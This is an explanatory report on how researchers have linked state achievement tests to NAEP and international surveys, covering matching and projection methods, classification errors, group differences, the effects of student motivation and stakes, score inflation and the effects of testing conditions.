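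That state had introduced a new form of its test in 1992. Scores often drop when a form is new and rise over the next two or three years as schools get used to it, so the state test probably understated how well students were doing. A second state had introduced its form in 1990, and its NAEP results at the low end fell short of the predictions, as one would expect if state scores had risen because schools had got used to the form. The other two states had used the same forms for years, but their links were also inaccurate, in opposite directions, and Linn and Kiplinger had no explanation.

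The predictions of each state's average were better, with errors of 1 to 4 points, and Linn and Kiplinger thought the method was reasonable for that purpose. But each state's predictions came from its own earlier link, which already reflected any lasting peculiarity of the state. Ercikan's results show what can happen when analysts apply one state's link to another, as a common national scale would require.

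### Correct percentages, misclassified students

Matching can get the percentage of students at each achievement level right while putting many individual students at the wrong level. In *Using Performance Standards to Link Statewide Achievement Results to NAEP*, Waltman (1997) studied 4th graders in Iowa's public schools and compared two ways of finding the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills scores that corresponded to NAEP's levels. One was equipercentile matching. In the other, called social moderation, judges read NAEP's descriptions of the levels and decided which Iowa scores fitted them.

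The judges set lower standards than NAEP's, so more students reached each level than NAEP reported. Equipercentile matching did better. Its percentages for different types of community were similar to NAEP's, so the link looked reasonably good by the usual test of subgroup stability.

However, some students had taken both tests, and their two classifications agreed only at low to moderate rates. The National Research Council committee reported that the two tests classified two-thirds or more of the students at the advanced level differently. A parent who was told, based on the Iowa test, that a child was "advanced" on NAEP's scale would probably have been misinformed.

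Two tests can disagree this much without being very different. If scores on both follow a bell curve, the correlation between them is 0.8, and each test labels its top 2 percent of students "advanced", then about 58 percent of the students labeled advanced on one test will not be labeled advanced on the other, even though the overall percentages match exactly. NAEP's short booklets give imprecise scores for individual students, which probably reduced the agreement in Iowa.

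Kentucky's education department used a similar method for the state's own test, which sorted students into four categories from "novice" to "distinguished". The department looked for the NAEP cut scores that would reproduce the percentage of students in each category. The National Research Council committee noted that schools' average mathematics scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.74 to 0.79, considerably lower than usual for equated tests. Matching the percentages did not reveal these low correlations.

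### The link between NAEP and TIMSS

The strongest evidence for distribution matching came from Johnson's link between NAEP and TIMSS. The US Department of Education wanted to tell states how their students compared with those in other countries, but few states had taken part in TIMSS as states. There was too little money to give the same students both tests, so Johnson matched the national results of the 1996 NAEP to those of the 1995 TIMSS. Each sample had about 7,000 students for each subject.

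Conditions for linking were more favorable than in the studies of state tests. Reviewers had found the surveys' content similar enough for broad comparisons, and in 8th grade the two score distributions had much the same shape. Each survey also used one set of procedures nationwide, whereas the state testing programs all differed from one another.

Minnesota had taken part in both surveys, and its results had played no part in building the link. The National Research Council committee compared the predicted and actual percentages of its 8th graders who reached two international benchmarks:

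| Subject and benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, top 10 percent internationally | 6 | 7 |
| Mathematics, top half | 62 | 57 |
| Science, top 10 percent internationally | 16 | 20 |
| Science, top half | 69 | 67 |

The predicted averages were also close, at 532 against an actual 529 in mathematics and 563 against 568 in science. Missouri and Oregon took TIMSS in 1997, and Johnson reported that their results were consistent with the predictions too.

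These checks allowed for a good deal of error. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of Minnesota's students in the top half in mathematics was about 54 to 71 percent for the prediction and 49 to 66 percent for the actual result. Gary Phillips, an associate commissioner at the National Center for Education Statistics, said the data had too much error to rank the states, as Lawton (1998) reported in *Ed. Dept. Shows Relationship Between NAEP, TIMSS*. The published report instead listed which countries would probably have done better than, worse than or about the same as each state.

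Johnson also calculated the link separately for boys and girls, black and Hispanic students, and public and private schools. None of the differences was statistically significant, but some were large. NAEP's average of 272 converted to 502 with the public-school link and 478 with the private-school link, a gap equivalent to about 9 NAEP points. The private-school sample was too small to tell whether the gap was real, so the significance test could easily have missed instability as large as Linn and Kiplinger found between boys and girls.

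The same project failed for younger children. In August 1997 the commissioner of education statistics postponed the results indefinitely because the predictions for 4th-grade mathematics did not match the actual scores in Colorado and Minnesota, as Lawton (1997) reported in *Ed. Dept. Delays International Data Comparison Again*. The committee's 1999 final report called the 8th-grade results "encouraging" and said only that data from other grades had not yet appeared.

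According to the National Center for Education Statistics' *2000 NAEP–1999 TIMSS Linking Report* (2005), the 4th-grade predictions were considerably too high in both states, and nobody established why. The statisticians discovered the problem only because those two states had taken part in both tests. When the center linked the tests again in 2011, it arranged for nine states to take part in TIMSS so it could check the predictions.

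## Studies in which the same students took both tests

If the same students take both tests, researchers can see how closely each student's two scores agree, which they cannot learn by matching two score distributions. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes this as the most direct way to build and check a link, but it is harder to arrange. Students may tire during the second test or pick up a hint from the first, and months may pass between the two. Researchers can balance the effects of tiredness by having half the students take the tests in the opposite order, but they cannot make students try equally hard on both. For this reason, the researchers who linked a military entrance test to NAEP came to doubt their link, even though it was very precise.

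### Predicting one score from another

With both scores for each student, analysts can use projection. The regression formula for predicting a score on test Y from a score *x* on test X is

$$\hat y=\mu_Y+r\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X)$$

This formula differs from linear equating only by including *r*, the correlation between the two tests. Because *r* is less than 1, it pulls every prediction toward the average. A student who does extremely well on X probably had good luck, or is strongest in skills that Y covers less, and will usually do a little less well on Y. Analysts cannot reverse the formula to predict X from Y, because that takes a separate regression, which also multiplies by *r*.

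The predicted scores have a standard deviation only *r* times as large as that of the real scores, where *r* is the correlation between the two tests. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, scores follow a bell curve, and students count as "advanced" if they score at least 1.5 standard deviations above average on Y. On the real test, 6.7 percent of students reach that level. For a predicted score to reach it, a student must be at least 1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875 standard deviations above average on X, and only about 3 percent are. Using predicted scores would therefore reduce the number of students counted as advanced by more than half.

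Statisticians can correct the percentage by treating each prediction as a range of possible scores. Real scores scatter around the predicted ones with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_Y\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

or 0.6 standard deviations if *r* is 0.8. A student two standard deviations above average on X has a predicted score of 1.6 and, given this scatter, about a 57 percent chance of reaching 1.5. For a student one standard deviation above average, the chance is about 12 percent. Adding up these chances for all students gives 6.7 percent again. The state then knows how many of its students are advanced but not which ones.

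The National Research Council's *Challenges of Linking to NAEP* (1999) warns that the percentage of students in each achievement level will depend on whether analysts designed the link for groups or individuals. A state that used projection for both purposes could send parents reports that did not add up to its published totals.

### How similar two tests are

Two tests can have a correlation below 1 because they measure different skills or because their scores contain random error. To separate the two causes, researchers estimate what the correlation would be without the random error:

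$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}}$$

Here *r<sub>XX</sub>* and *r<sub>YY</sub>* are the reliabilities of the two tests. A test's reliability is roughly the expected correlation between two equivalent forms of it.

When Virginia replaced the Iowa Tests with the Stanford 9, a representative sample of 596 students took both 8th-grade mathematics tests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.81. The National Research Council committee called this high but thought it still showed some real differences between the tests. That judgment depends on the tests' reliabilities, which the committee did not report. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the correlation corrected for random error would be 0.81 ÷ 0.9 = 0.9. If both were only 0.81, the corrected correlation would be 1, and random error would explain all the disagreement. The reading and mathematics parts of another commercial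 series had reliabilities from 0.85 to 0.95, so the committee was probably right.

Correcting the correlation for random error helps researchers judge whether two tests measure the same thing, but it does not make anyone's predicted score more accurate. Real scores contain that error, so the size of the prediction errors, about 0.59 standard deviations, depends on the uncorrected correlation of 0.81. Virginia checked its link by using the last year of Iowa results to predict the next year's Stanford results. The predictions were close for the state as a whole, but their accuracy varied substantially among districts.

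Connecticut linked its own mastery test to the Metropolitan Achievement Test, a commercial series. Schools in a federal program for disadvantaged students had to report how those students compared with a national sample, and the state wanted to provide that comparison from a single test. Tucker (1991), in *Obtaining Norm-Referenced Scores from Criterion-Referenced Tests*, established the link with half of the students who had taken both tests in 1989 and checked it with the other half, using about 1,600 to 3,200 students in each check.

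Correlations between the state and Metropolitan tests ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, depending on the subject and grade. Two forms of the Metropolitan test had correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with each other, so the state test was almost as good a substitute for one form as the other form was. Predicted group averages were off by less than 0.7 points on a reading test of 60 questions and a mathematics test of 30. Predictions for individual students were off by an average of about 5 points in reading and 2 in mathematics.

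Students' scores would also have changed if they had taken another form of the Metropolitan test. In 4th-grade reading, the standard deviation of the differences was 6.2 points between two Metropolitan forms and 7.9 points between actual scores and scores predicted from the state test. In 8th grade, it was slightly smaller for the state test's predictions (6.2 points) than for the two forms (6.4). The comparison favored the state test because Tucker took the figures for the two forms from a national sample whose scores were more spread out than Connecticut's.

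Tucker thought the Connecticut link had been quite stable, but a later study by Peter Behuniak and Tucker found that it had shifted somewhat over two years. They expected the tests to keep drifting apart because teachers were following the state's objectives. Connecticut had hoped to avoid double testing, but it re-established the link every year by having all students who took the state test also take one part of the Metropolitan test.

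### Eight reading tests on one scale

Specialists had long worried about converting scores between different tests. *Utility and Validity of NAEP Linking Efforts* (Linn, McLaughlin and Thissen, 2009) describes a 1964 symposium at which four leading experts warned that such conversions would probably hold only for the groups used to develop them. Less than a decade later, Congress requested a link among commercial reading tests so that it could evaluate Title I, the main federal program for disadvantaged students, whichever test a school used. The resulting Anchor Test Study is the strongest example of successfully linking different tests.

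The researchers chose eight tests that accounted for almost 90 percent of the reading tests then in use in the states. About 200,000 students took part in the norming phase, which established how a national sample performed. For the linking phase, the researchers formed 21 groups of about 5,000 students. Each student took two tests, and the combination varied by group. The researchers then put all eight tests on the scale of the Metropolitan test.

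Teachers could use the user's manual, *Anchor Test Study* by Bianchini and Loret (1974), to convert a child's score on one test to the equivalent score on another. It covered vocabulary, comprehension and total reading scores in grades 4 to 6. Schools could also use it to compare their average scores with those of other schools. The 97-page manual cost $1.90, while the whole study filled 34 volumes and cost the government more than $1 million.

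The National Research Council committee found that the study had linked the tests closely enough to give comparable scores, and considered it a model for developing links. But the tables were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because the tests had changed. Two of the eight editions dated from 1964. Researchers would have had to repeat the procedure for every new test and recheck the old links regularly in case schools began teaching to one test and not the others.

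The study is good evidence that researchers can link tests with similar content, even when different companies publish them. It was less useful for linking the tests of the late 1990s. California's abandoned 1996 plan would have used a similar design, but many experts said that commercial tests had grown too different in content and format since the 1970s. Under the plan, schools could also have earned money for high scores, so districts would have had a reason to choose the test that best suited their curriculum. The National Academies committee expected a new study to cost substantially more than the first because tests had become more varied and changed more often.

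### Links that differ between groups

Even the Anchor Test Study produced links that were not similar across racial groups, though they were reasonably similar for boys and girls. Twenty years later, researchers in North Carolina found the same problem.

North Carolina wanted to estimate its NAEP results for years when it did not take part in NAEP. *Projecting to the NAEP Scale* (Williams, Billeaud and colleagues, 1995) used regression to predict those results from the state's 8th-grade mathematics test. The data came from 2,824 students in 99 schools, who answered questions from a short form of the state test and two blocks of published NAEP questions. Some students answered the NAEP questions first and others last, and the order affected their scores.

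The projection predicted statewide figures, such as the average, with only modest error. But separate links for two ethnic groups differed by about 0.28 standard deviations, or roughly 9 NAEP points. The National Research Council committee thought that regression itself might have caused part of this gap.

This can happen even if two tests measure exactly the same skill. Suppose one group averages 0.8 standard deviations higher than another on both tests, and random error accounts for 15 percent of the variance in scores within each group. A separate regression for each group pulls a student's predicted score 15 percent of the way toward that group's average. Two students with the same score but from different groups will then get predictions that differ by 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 standard deviations.

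In practice the state would also use one link for everyone, which would lie between the two groups' links, so neither group's predictions would be off by the full 0.28. After allowing for both points, the committee still found an average difference of at least 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, or about 3 to 7 NAEP points, and warned that this difference could mislead people.

These errors can affect averages too. Williams and colleagues applied their projection to North Carolina's school districts and found that the predicted averages varied about as widely as state averages had on the 1992 NAEP. If the link is off by 0.15 standard deviations for one group, the predicted average for a district where nearly all students belong to that group will be off by almost as much.

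Analysts who predict results for groups can add ethnicity to the regression, but they then have to decide which other background information to include. Linn and colleagues noted that the North Carolina researchers called this one of the main problems with their link and said that any informative use of the link would require untestable assumptions.

The link also had to stay accurate over time. In the journal version of *Projecting to the NAEP Scale*, Williams, Billeaud and colleagues (1998) compared their predictions with North Carolina's actual 1996 NAEP results. The National Research Council committee reported evidence that scores had improved somewhat more on the state test than on NAEP. An old link would therefore predict NAEP results that were too high.

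### Two estimates for the same countries

Two teams linked NAEP to the 1991 International Assessment of Educational Progress, an international survey that predated TIMSS. Albert Beaton and Eugenio Gonzalez had no data on students who had taken both tests, so they matched the averages and standard deviations of the two American samples. Peter Pashley and Gary Phillips gave both assessments to 1,609 American 8th graders in 1992 and used projection. Linn and Kiplinger compared the teams' estimates of how many students in other countries would reach NAEP's achievement levels in mathematics:

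| Country and level | Matching (percent) | Projection (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, proficient or higher | 10.7 | 10.4 to 13.0 |
| South Korea, proficient or higher | 52.2 | 38.2 to 43.1 |
| Taiwan, proficient or higher | 54.1 | 34.6 to 39.3 |
| Taiwan, advanced | 24.4 | 5.3 to 7.5 |

The estimates agree for Spain, whose students answered 55 percent of the international questions correctly on average, the same as American students. They differ widely for South Korea and Taiwan, where the average was 73 percent.

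The formulas explain at least part of this difference. Matching does not use the correlation between the two tests, so a country that is one standard deviation above the American average on one test stays one standard deviation above it on the other. Under projection with a correlation of 0.8, the country would be only 0.8 standard deviations above. The two methods give the same result at the American average and differ more the further a country is from it. The teams also used different data; Beaton and Gonzalez used NAEP results from 1990.

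When Pashley and Phillips used their link to predict NAEP results for the United States as a whole, the predicted shares of students at each level were within 1 to 3 percentage points of the real ones. The National Research Council committee put the errors at 0.01 to 0.10 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the link worked for the American population. Using it for Taiwan also assumed that the two tests were related in the same way among Taiwanese students, which nobody could check without giving them NAEP. Projection used better data than matching did, but these studies cannot show which method's estimate for Taiwan was closer to the truth.

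### Placing individual students

Donald McLaughlin most directly tested whether state scores could predict a student's NAEP score. In four states, he matched students in the 1996 NAEP mathematics sample with their results on the state's own test, which gave eight samples of 1,852 to 2,444 students in 4th and 8th grade. According to Linn and colleagues, the correlations between the two tests were above 0.75 in three states and lower in the fourth.

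The National Research Council committee reported two sources of error. NAEP's own measurement error had a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points in three states and 12.5 in the other. The error from predicting NAEP scores with a different test had a standard deviation of 16 to 20 points. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the total is about 18 to 22 points:

$$\sqrt{9^2+16^2}\approx 18\qquad\qquad\sqrt{10^2+20^2}\approx 22$$

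A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, so it would be about 71 to 86 NAEP points wide. Asking each student more NAEP questions would narrow it only a little, because even if this removed all of NAEP's measurement error, the prediction error alone would leave an interval 63 to 78 points wide.

These intervals are very wide compared with the achievement levels. In 8th-grade mathematics in the early 1990s, "proficient" began at 294 points and "advanced" at 331, 37 points higher. Even if a student's predicted score is exactly halfway between these cutoffs, an error with a standard deviation of 20 points leaves about a one in three chance that the student belongs in a different level.

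*Three Designs for Embedding*, a chapter of the second committee's report (National Academies Press), calculates what such an interval would mean for a whole population. About 70 percent of students would be placed in the correct level, 14 percent in a level too low and 16 percent in a level too high.

The link was still much better than no information. The National Research Council committee advised comparing an interval's width with what it would be without the link, but could not do this with McLaughlin's data. NAEP's usual standard deviation allows a rough comparison. Guessing the national average for every student would give errors with a standard deviation of about 33 points and an interval about 129 points wide. The state test therefore reduced the uncertainty by between a third and nearly half.

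Not all of the remaining error was random. In all four states, the links differed noticeably by minority status and by school district.

The National Research Council committee's example of an accuracy target for individual students was to classify at least 95 percent of them correctly as proficient or not proficient on NAEP. McLaughlin's link seems to fall far short of this, but the 70 percent figure is for placing students in the correct one of four levels, which is harder than placing them above or below a single cut score.

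NWEA's *Predicting Performance on the North Carolina End-of-Grade (NC EOG) Assessments* (2025) links the state's tests to the company's own MAP Growth tests, using about 9,000 to 16,000 students per grade and subject. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.87. With a single cut score, MAP Growth scores correctly predicted whether a student was proficient on the state test for 82 to 88 percent of students. This is below the 95 percent target, even though both tests are current and the samples are very large.

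Few pairs of tests could meet that target if about half of the students were proficient. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the students pass each test, the proportion who get the same result on both is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.8 gives about 80 percent agreement, and 95 percent agreement requires a correlation of about 0.99. The two forms of the Metropolitan test, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.87, would agree for only about 81 to 84 percent of students. Reaching 95 percent is much easier when few students pass. If 6.7 percent of students are advanced, an analyst who labels nobody advanced will classify about 93 percent of students correctly.

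An ordinary retest could also miss the 95 percent target, so missing it is weak evidence against a link. The more serious objection is that links between different tests favor some groups over others, which equivalent forms of one test should not do.

### Why averages can be accurate when individual scores are not

The average for a large group can be accurate because random errors mostly cancel. Suppose the random error in one student's predicted score has a standard deviation of *s*, and the link is off by a fixed amount *b* for everyone in the group. If the random errors are independent, the typical error in the average of *n* students is

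$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}}$$

If *s* is 20 NAEP points, as in McLaughlin's study, the typical errors would be as follows. The last column assumes that the link is also off by 3.3 points (0.1 standard deviations) for the whole group.

| Students in the group | Random error only (points) | Random error and a bias of 3.3 points (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 150 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
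| 2,500 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

The committee's example target for comparing districts, 0.05 standard deviations, is about 1.65 NAEP points. A group of 150 students is enough to meet it if the only error is random, but no number of students is enough when the bias is present. Even without the bias, real groups would probably need more than 150 students, because students in the same school share teachers and lessons, so their errors are not fully independent.

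Statewide predictions can be accurate because a state has thousands of students and the link comes from a sample of the same population, so the errors for different groups largely cancel out in the total. They no longer do if analysts apply the link to a district or another state with a different mix of students.

The bias adds almost nothing to the error in one student's score, because the random error is so much larger. According to the National Research Council committee's summary, the Anchor Test Study's scale was accurate for individuals, but results for whole schools or districts would contain more error. This odd finding may arise because a small bias could be acceptable beside the random error in a child's score and still be too large for comparing schools.

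Links between the two main American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, show the same pattern. The testing companies build their conversion tables from the scores of students who took both. Linn and colleagues described a comparison of tables based on applicants to two colleges. The same ACT score converted to SAT totals up to 40 points apart, on a scale from 400 to 1600. A college that used the wrong table to calculate its applicants' average SAT score could be off by that much. But when analysts replaced the national table with each college's own, the consistency of decisions about applicants near the admission cutoff changed by only about 0.01, because those applicants' scores already contained at least as much error from other sources.

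## Evidence on stakes, motivation and testing conditions

A test's stakes are its consequences for the students who take it or for the people responsible for them. Stakes can distort a link between tests in two ways. Students may try harder if the result counts, and over the years teachers may aim their lessons at the test that counts, making its scores rise faster than those on other tests. NAEP had no consequences for students or their schools, while many state tests affected graduation or school ratings. Links between NAEP and state tests could therefore be distorted in both ways.

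### A precise link that its makers doubted

Bloxom and colleagues (1995) linked the US military's entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, to NAEP's 12th-grade mathematics scale. They gave NAEP questions to 8,239 applicants for military service and used projection to predict NAEP scores from all ten parts of the entrance test. The National Research Council committee reported that separate links for low and high scorers differed by only about 0.02 standard deviations, or less than one NAEP point.

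The researchers doubted the link anyway, because it ranked the applicants much lower on the NAEP scale than the entrance test's norms for Americans aged 17 to 23 did. They suspected the applicants had not tried hard on the NAEP questions, knowing the results would not count.

The statistical checks could not have revealed the effect of poor effort on the link. If poor effort lowers everyone's NAEP score by about the same number of points, the links for low and high scorers shift together and still agree. Testing more applicants would make the link more precise without correcting the error.

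Low effort was inferred, and other explanations are possible. NAEP's 12th graders also had nothing at stake, so low effort would make the comparison unfair only if the applicants tried even less hard than those students. The comparison groups also differed, which could explain part of the gap. The entrance test's norms covered young people in general, including those who had left school, while NAEP tested students who were still in 12th grade.

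### Raising the stakes of NAEP questions

The National Center for Education Statistics paid for two studies of whether low effort was reducing NAEP scores. For one, *Raising the Stakes of Test Administration*, Kiplinger and Linn (1993) added 17 published NAEP mathematics questions to Georgia's 8th-grade state test in May 1992 and compared the results with those of Georgia students who had answered the same questions in the 1990 NAEP. Students did not receive their own scores on the state test, but officials used the results to evaluate schools' programs and allocate money for remedial teaching.

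Each student answered either the first nine questions or the last eight. Each set appeared in two booklets, after different subjects in each, and similar groups of students received each booklet.

| Questions | Students in 1992 | Change from 1990 (SD) | Difference between booklets in 1992 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine | 40,403 | +0.18 | 0.04 |
| Last eight | 40,433 | −0.04 | 0.15 |

Kiplinger and Linn suggested that higher stakes might help only with easier questions, because trying harder does not help students who lack the knowledge to answer. Nationally, fewer than 40 percent of students had answered most of the harder questions correctly, according to Education Week's *Incentives May Boost Test Scores, Two Studies Find* (1993). But the question with the sharpest drop, 8 percentage points, was the easiest of the last eight. Its move from tenth place in its NAEP block to first in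 its section of the state test may have made it harder.

The students in 1992 had also received two or three more months of teaching, because NAEP had tested in February. They reached the NAEP questions at the end of a test that took about four and a half hours. Because of these differences, the study cannot isolate the effect of stakes. Kiplinger and Linn concluded that NAEP scores would not be much higher if NAEP had the same stakes as Georgia's test. That seems reasonable, but the study provides little evidence about tests that decide whether a student graduates.

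### Paying students for correct answers

The other study tested stakes for the students themselves. In 1992 Harold O'Neil's team gave published NAEP mathematics questions to 749 8th graders and 719 12th graders in southern California. The researchers randomly assigned students to hear NAEP's standard instructions, an offer of $1 for each correct answer, or instructions that presented the test as a competition or a personal challenge. Some 12th graders could instead win a certificate.

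Only the offer of money raised scores, and only in 8th grade. The largest effect was 0.41 standard deviations, on easy questions among students who remembered the offer. This was a best case because it left out students who did not remember, and about a third of all students did not remember which instructions they had received.

O'Neil, Abedi and colleagues thought that $1 might be too little for 12th graders and that many had not believed the offer. In *Monetary Incentives for Low-Stakes Tests* (2001), they therefore offered $10 for each correct answer to questions from TIMSS, the international survey. To convince students that the offer was real, they first paid them $20 in cash for answering two very easy questions. The average student in the paid group earned about $100 in an hour.

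The researchers expected a gain of half a standard deviation but found no significant difference among the 393 students in 12th grade in the main analysis. A second experiment, with 166 students in advanced mathematics courses, gave the same result, although paid students earned about $200 on average. In both experiments, paid students reported trying harder, but students who reported more effort did not score higher.

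These results are strong evidence against a gain of 0.5 standard deviations but only weak evidence against a small one. With 393 students in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1 standard deviations, so the main experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.15. The results also may not hold for American 12th graders in general, because more than half of the students came from homes where nobody spoke English.

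Braun, Kirsch and Yamamoto (2011), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Monetary Incentives on Performance*, gave a reading test modeled on NAEP to about 2,600 12th graders in 59 schools across seven states. One group received $20 in advance, and another received $5 plus $15 for a correct answer to each of two randomly chosen questions. Education Week (2010) reported that both payments raised scores compared with no payment.

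A draft review for the National Assessment Governing Board (2016) combined the NAEP experiments and estimated an average gain of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 3 NAEP points. It drew on three reports, two of which described the same California experiment. The review covered only studies of NAEP, so its average excludes the $10 experiment, which had a notable negative result.

Other experiments found larger effects. Kiplinger and Linn described one by Brown and Walberg in three Chicago schools, where some teachers read an extra script asking students to do as well as possible for themselves, their parents and their teacher. The students were not paid, but classes that heard the script scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than classes that heard only the standard instructions.

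In a later experiment, researchers estimated that greater effort would raise American scores on PISA, an international test, by 22 to 24 points, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The gains came mostly from students near the American average, according to THE Journal's *Motivation a Major Factor in U.S. Student Test Performance* (2017). Paying students had little effect on those far below the average.

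*The Behavioralist Goes to School* (Levitt, List and colleagues, 2012) reports field experiments with thousands of students in which rewards lost their effect if students had to wait for them. The consequences of a state test usually arrive weeks or months later, so experiments that pay students cash on the day may overstate how much those consequences increase effort.

NAEP officials replied that the motivation problem was presumably the same from year to year and state to state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If Students Are Paid, Test Scores Rise, Study Finds*. If so, it would not affect trends or comparisons between states. A link could also account for a constant loss of points if the students in the linking study lost as many points as everyone else. But if extra effort helps average students and does little for the weakest, the loss is not constant, and the link will be wrong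 by different amounts at different score levels.

The problem was probably smaller in the grades Congress had asked about. In the studies that the National Assessment Governing Board review covered, 42 percent of 12th graders said they had tried less hard on NAEP than on other tests, compared with 17 percent of 8th graders and 9 percent of 4th graders. The $10 experiment shows that such self-reports may have little connection with scores.

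### State scores that rise faster than NAEP scores

Teaching to a test can make an initially accurate link inaccurate. The National Research Council committee saw scores improve somewhat more on the state test than on NAEP in both Kentucky and North Carolina. It reasoned that lessons gradually move closer to the content of the state test, so the test becomes easier for each new group of students. Teachers have no such reason to prepare students for NAEP, so its difficulty stays about the same.

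Kentucky's gains were large enough to raise the question of whether students had really learned more. Koretz and Barron (1998) examined this in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, using NAEP as a check. Students who know more mathematics should do at least somewhat better on any good mathematics test, but if they have mostly learned what the state's questions look like, their gains will be much smaller on other tests, which researchers call score inflation.

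Texas provides clearer figures. Students there had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected the evaluation of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared 4th-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998. On NAEP, white students gained 0.13 standard deviations and students of color gained 0.15. On the state test, gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations across groups, and black and Hispanic students gained more than white students.

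A link that was accurate in 1994 would therefore have overestimated 1998 NAEP scores by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, or 6 to 11 points. The error would have been largest for black and Hispanic students, so officials using the link would have thought that the gap between groups was closing faster than NAEP showed.

Low effort on NAEP is unlikely to explain the larger gain on the state test. Klein and colleagues argued that any such effect should be fairly constant over time, so it would lower scores in both years without changing the gain. Students might have tried harder on the state test as its consequences became more familiar, but the study did not measure this. Students could also have learned more of the material that the state test covered and NAEP did not. Whatever the cause, the unequal gains make the earlier conversion between the two tests wrong.

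More recent data show slower drift across the country. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state and NAEP trends from 2009 to 2024, using only periods when a state's test stayed comparable. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Earlier researchers estimated 0.08 for four states in the 1990s and for 26 states from 2003 to 2005. Even at the lower rate, a link would be off by 0.25 standard deviations, or about 8 NAEP points, after ten years.

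Subtracting the average drift would not correct the error in each state. The correlation between the true changes on the two tests was between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the period and on assumptions about measurement error. Even so, a statistically adjusted state trend can sometimes estimate the true NAEP change better than the NAEP results themselves, because NAEP's small samples make its two-year changes imprecise.

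State scores have risen faster than NAEP scores, on average, in several periods and many states, so anyone using a link to NAEP needs to recheck it regularly. The faster rise does not prove that state scores were inflated, because the tests cover different material and states sometimes change what they teach.

### Choosing the most favorable test

Stakes can also affect officials' choice of test. The National Research Council committee reported fears that districts would exploit the choice of tests in California's 1996 plan, but the state dropped the plan before any district could do so.

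Letting districts choose their test can create bias even if every link is accurate on average. Suppose a district's converted score varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 0.1, because some tests suit its lessons better. If these differences follow a bell curve, a district that picks the best of five tests will gain about 0.12 standard deviations on average. With 40 tests, it will gain about 0.22, or 7 NAEP points. Districts that know their own curriculum well will gain more than those that choose without checking how well each test fits.

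Individual students could similarly exploit differences in reliability. The committee repeated advice well known among testing specialists that a student who expects to do poorly and can choose between two forms should take the less reliable one. Its larger random error makes an undeserved high score more likely, though also an undeserved low one.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

Small changes in a test can alter its results even when incentives stay the same. After changes to how NAEP measured reading, its 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Researchers suspected that the changes in measurement had caused the drop and studied them one by one. According to the National Research Council committee, they found many very small effects that together made a substantial difference, though none could have caused the drop alone.

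The test's booklets, timing and administration changed between 1984 and 1986. Kiplinger and Linn noted that 17-year-olds' average result on 23 questions that appeared in both years fell by an amount equivalent to 0.12 standard deviations. Some of the decline may have been real, but specialists generally attributed much of it to the changed conditions. An error of 0.12 is small for one student but large for a national average, and it is more than twice the error that the linking committee gave as an example target for comparing districts.

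The two booklets in Georgia provide unusually direct evidence of a context effect, a change in performance caused by a question's surroundings. Similar groups of about 20,000 students answered the same eight questions in the same position, but the questions followed the mathematics section in one booklet and the science section in the other. The results differed by 0.15 standard deviations, almost as much as the gain on the easier questions that might have come from higher stakes.

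The embedding committee listed many other possible causes, including page layout and the number of answer choices. Students get tired, so a question tends to be harder at the end of a long test. A question on the Pythagorean theorem may be easier if similar questions surround it, and one question can accidentally give away the answer to another. How often students skip questions that require a written answer also depends partly on where those questions appear.

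The National Academies committee found extensive research on context effects but no reliable way to predict their size. Some effects were large and others small, sometimes for unknown reasons. Test makers can reduce the risk of these effects by keeping blocks of questions intact and in the same position, but they cannot be sure they have eliminated it.

### The date of the test

Students who take a test later in the school year have had more time to learn the material. NAEP tested over a three-month period in winter, while states chose their own dates. The National Academies committee estimated that a three-month difference could change a state's average 4th-grade reading score by up to 16 NAEP points. In 1998, 16 points separated Massachusetts, which ranked 5th, from Arkansas, which ranked 31st.

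The committee calculated the figure of 16 points in three months from an assumed rate of growth, not from an experiment in which students took NAEP on different dates. The figure looks much too high, because it would mean 48 points in a nine-month school year. In 1998 the average 8th grader, with four more years of school, was only a little under 50 points ahead of the average 4th grader on NAEP's reading scale.

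That difference implies growth of about 12 points a year, or 4 points in three months. Fourth graders may learn faster than this average, but probably not four times as fast. Even 4 points would be enough to reorder states with similar scores. If mathematics scores grow at a similar rate, the later test date could also explain roughly half of the 0.18 gain on the easier questions in Georgia.

Testing on the same date would not make conditions equal across states, because states teach topics at different times. Testing on different dates creates a security problem. If one state gives a test in October and another gives the same test in April, teachers and students in the second state may learn what was on it beforehand. Some states published all their questions every year, while others published none.

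### Which students take the test, and with what help

States had different rules about excluding students with disabilities or limited English. In most states, schools or local committees decided whether students with limited English would take the state test. These students made up more than 20 percent of enrollment in some states, including California and New Mexico, so these decisions could noticeably change a state's average score.

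For example, suppose a state excludes an additional 5 percent of its students, who would have scored 1.5 standard deviations below the average. The average of the remaining students rises by

$$\frac{0.05\times1.5}{0.95}\approx0.08$$

standard deviations, or about 2.6 NAEP points, although nobody has learned anything.

After the 1998 NAEP reading results, researchers at the Educational Testing Service examined whether states had improved partly by excluding more low-achieving students. Under their worst-case assumptions, higher exclusion rates might have appreciably increased the gains of at least two states, according to the National Academies' *Common Measures for Purposes Other Than Individual Scores*. The actual effect may have been smaller.

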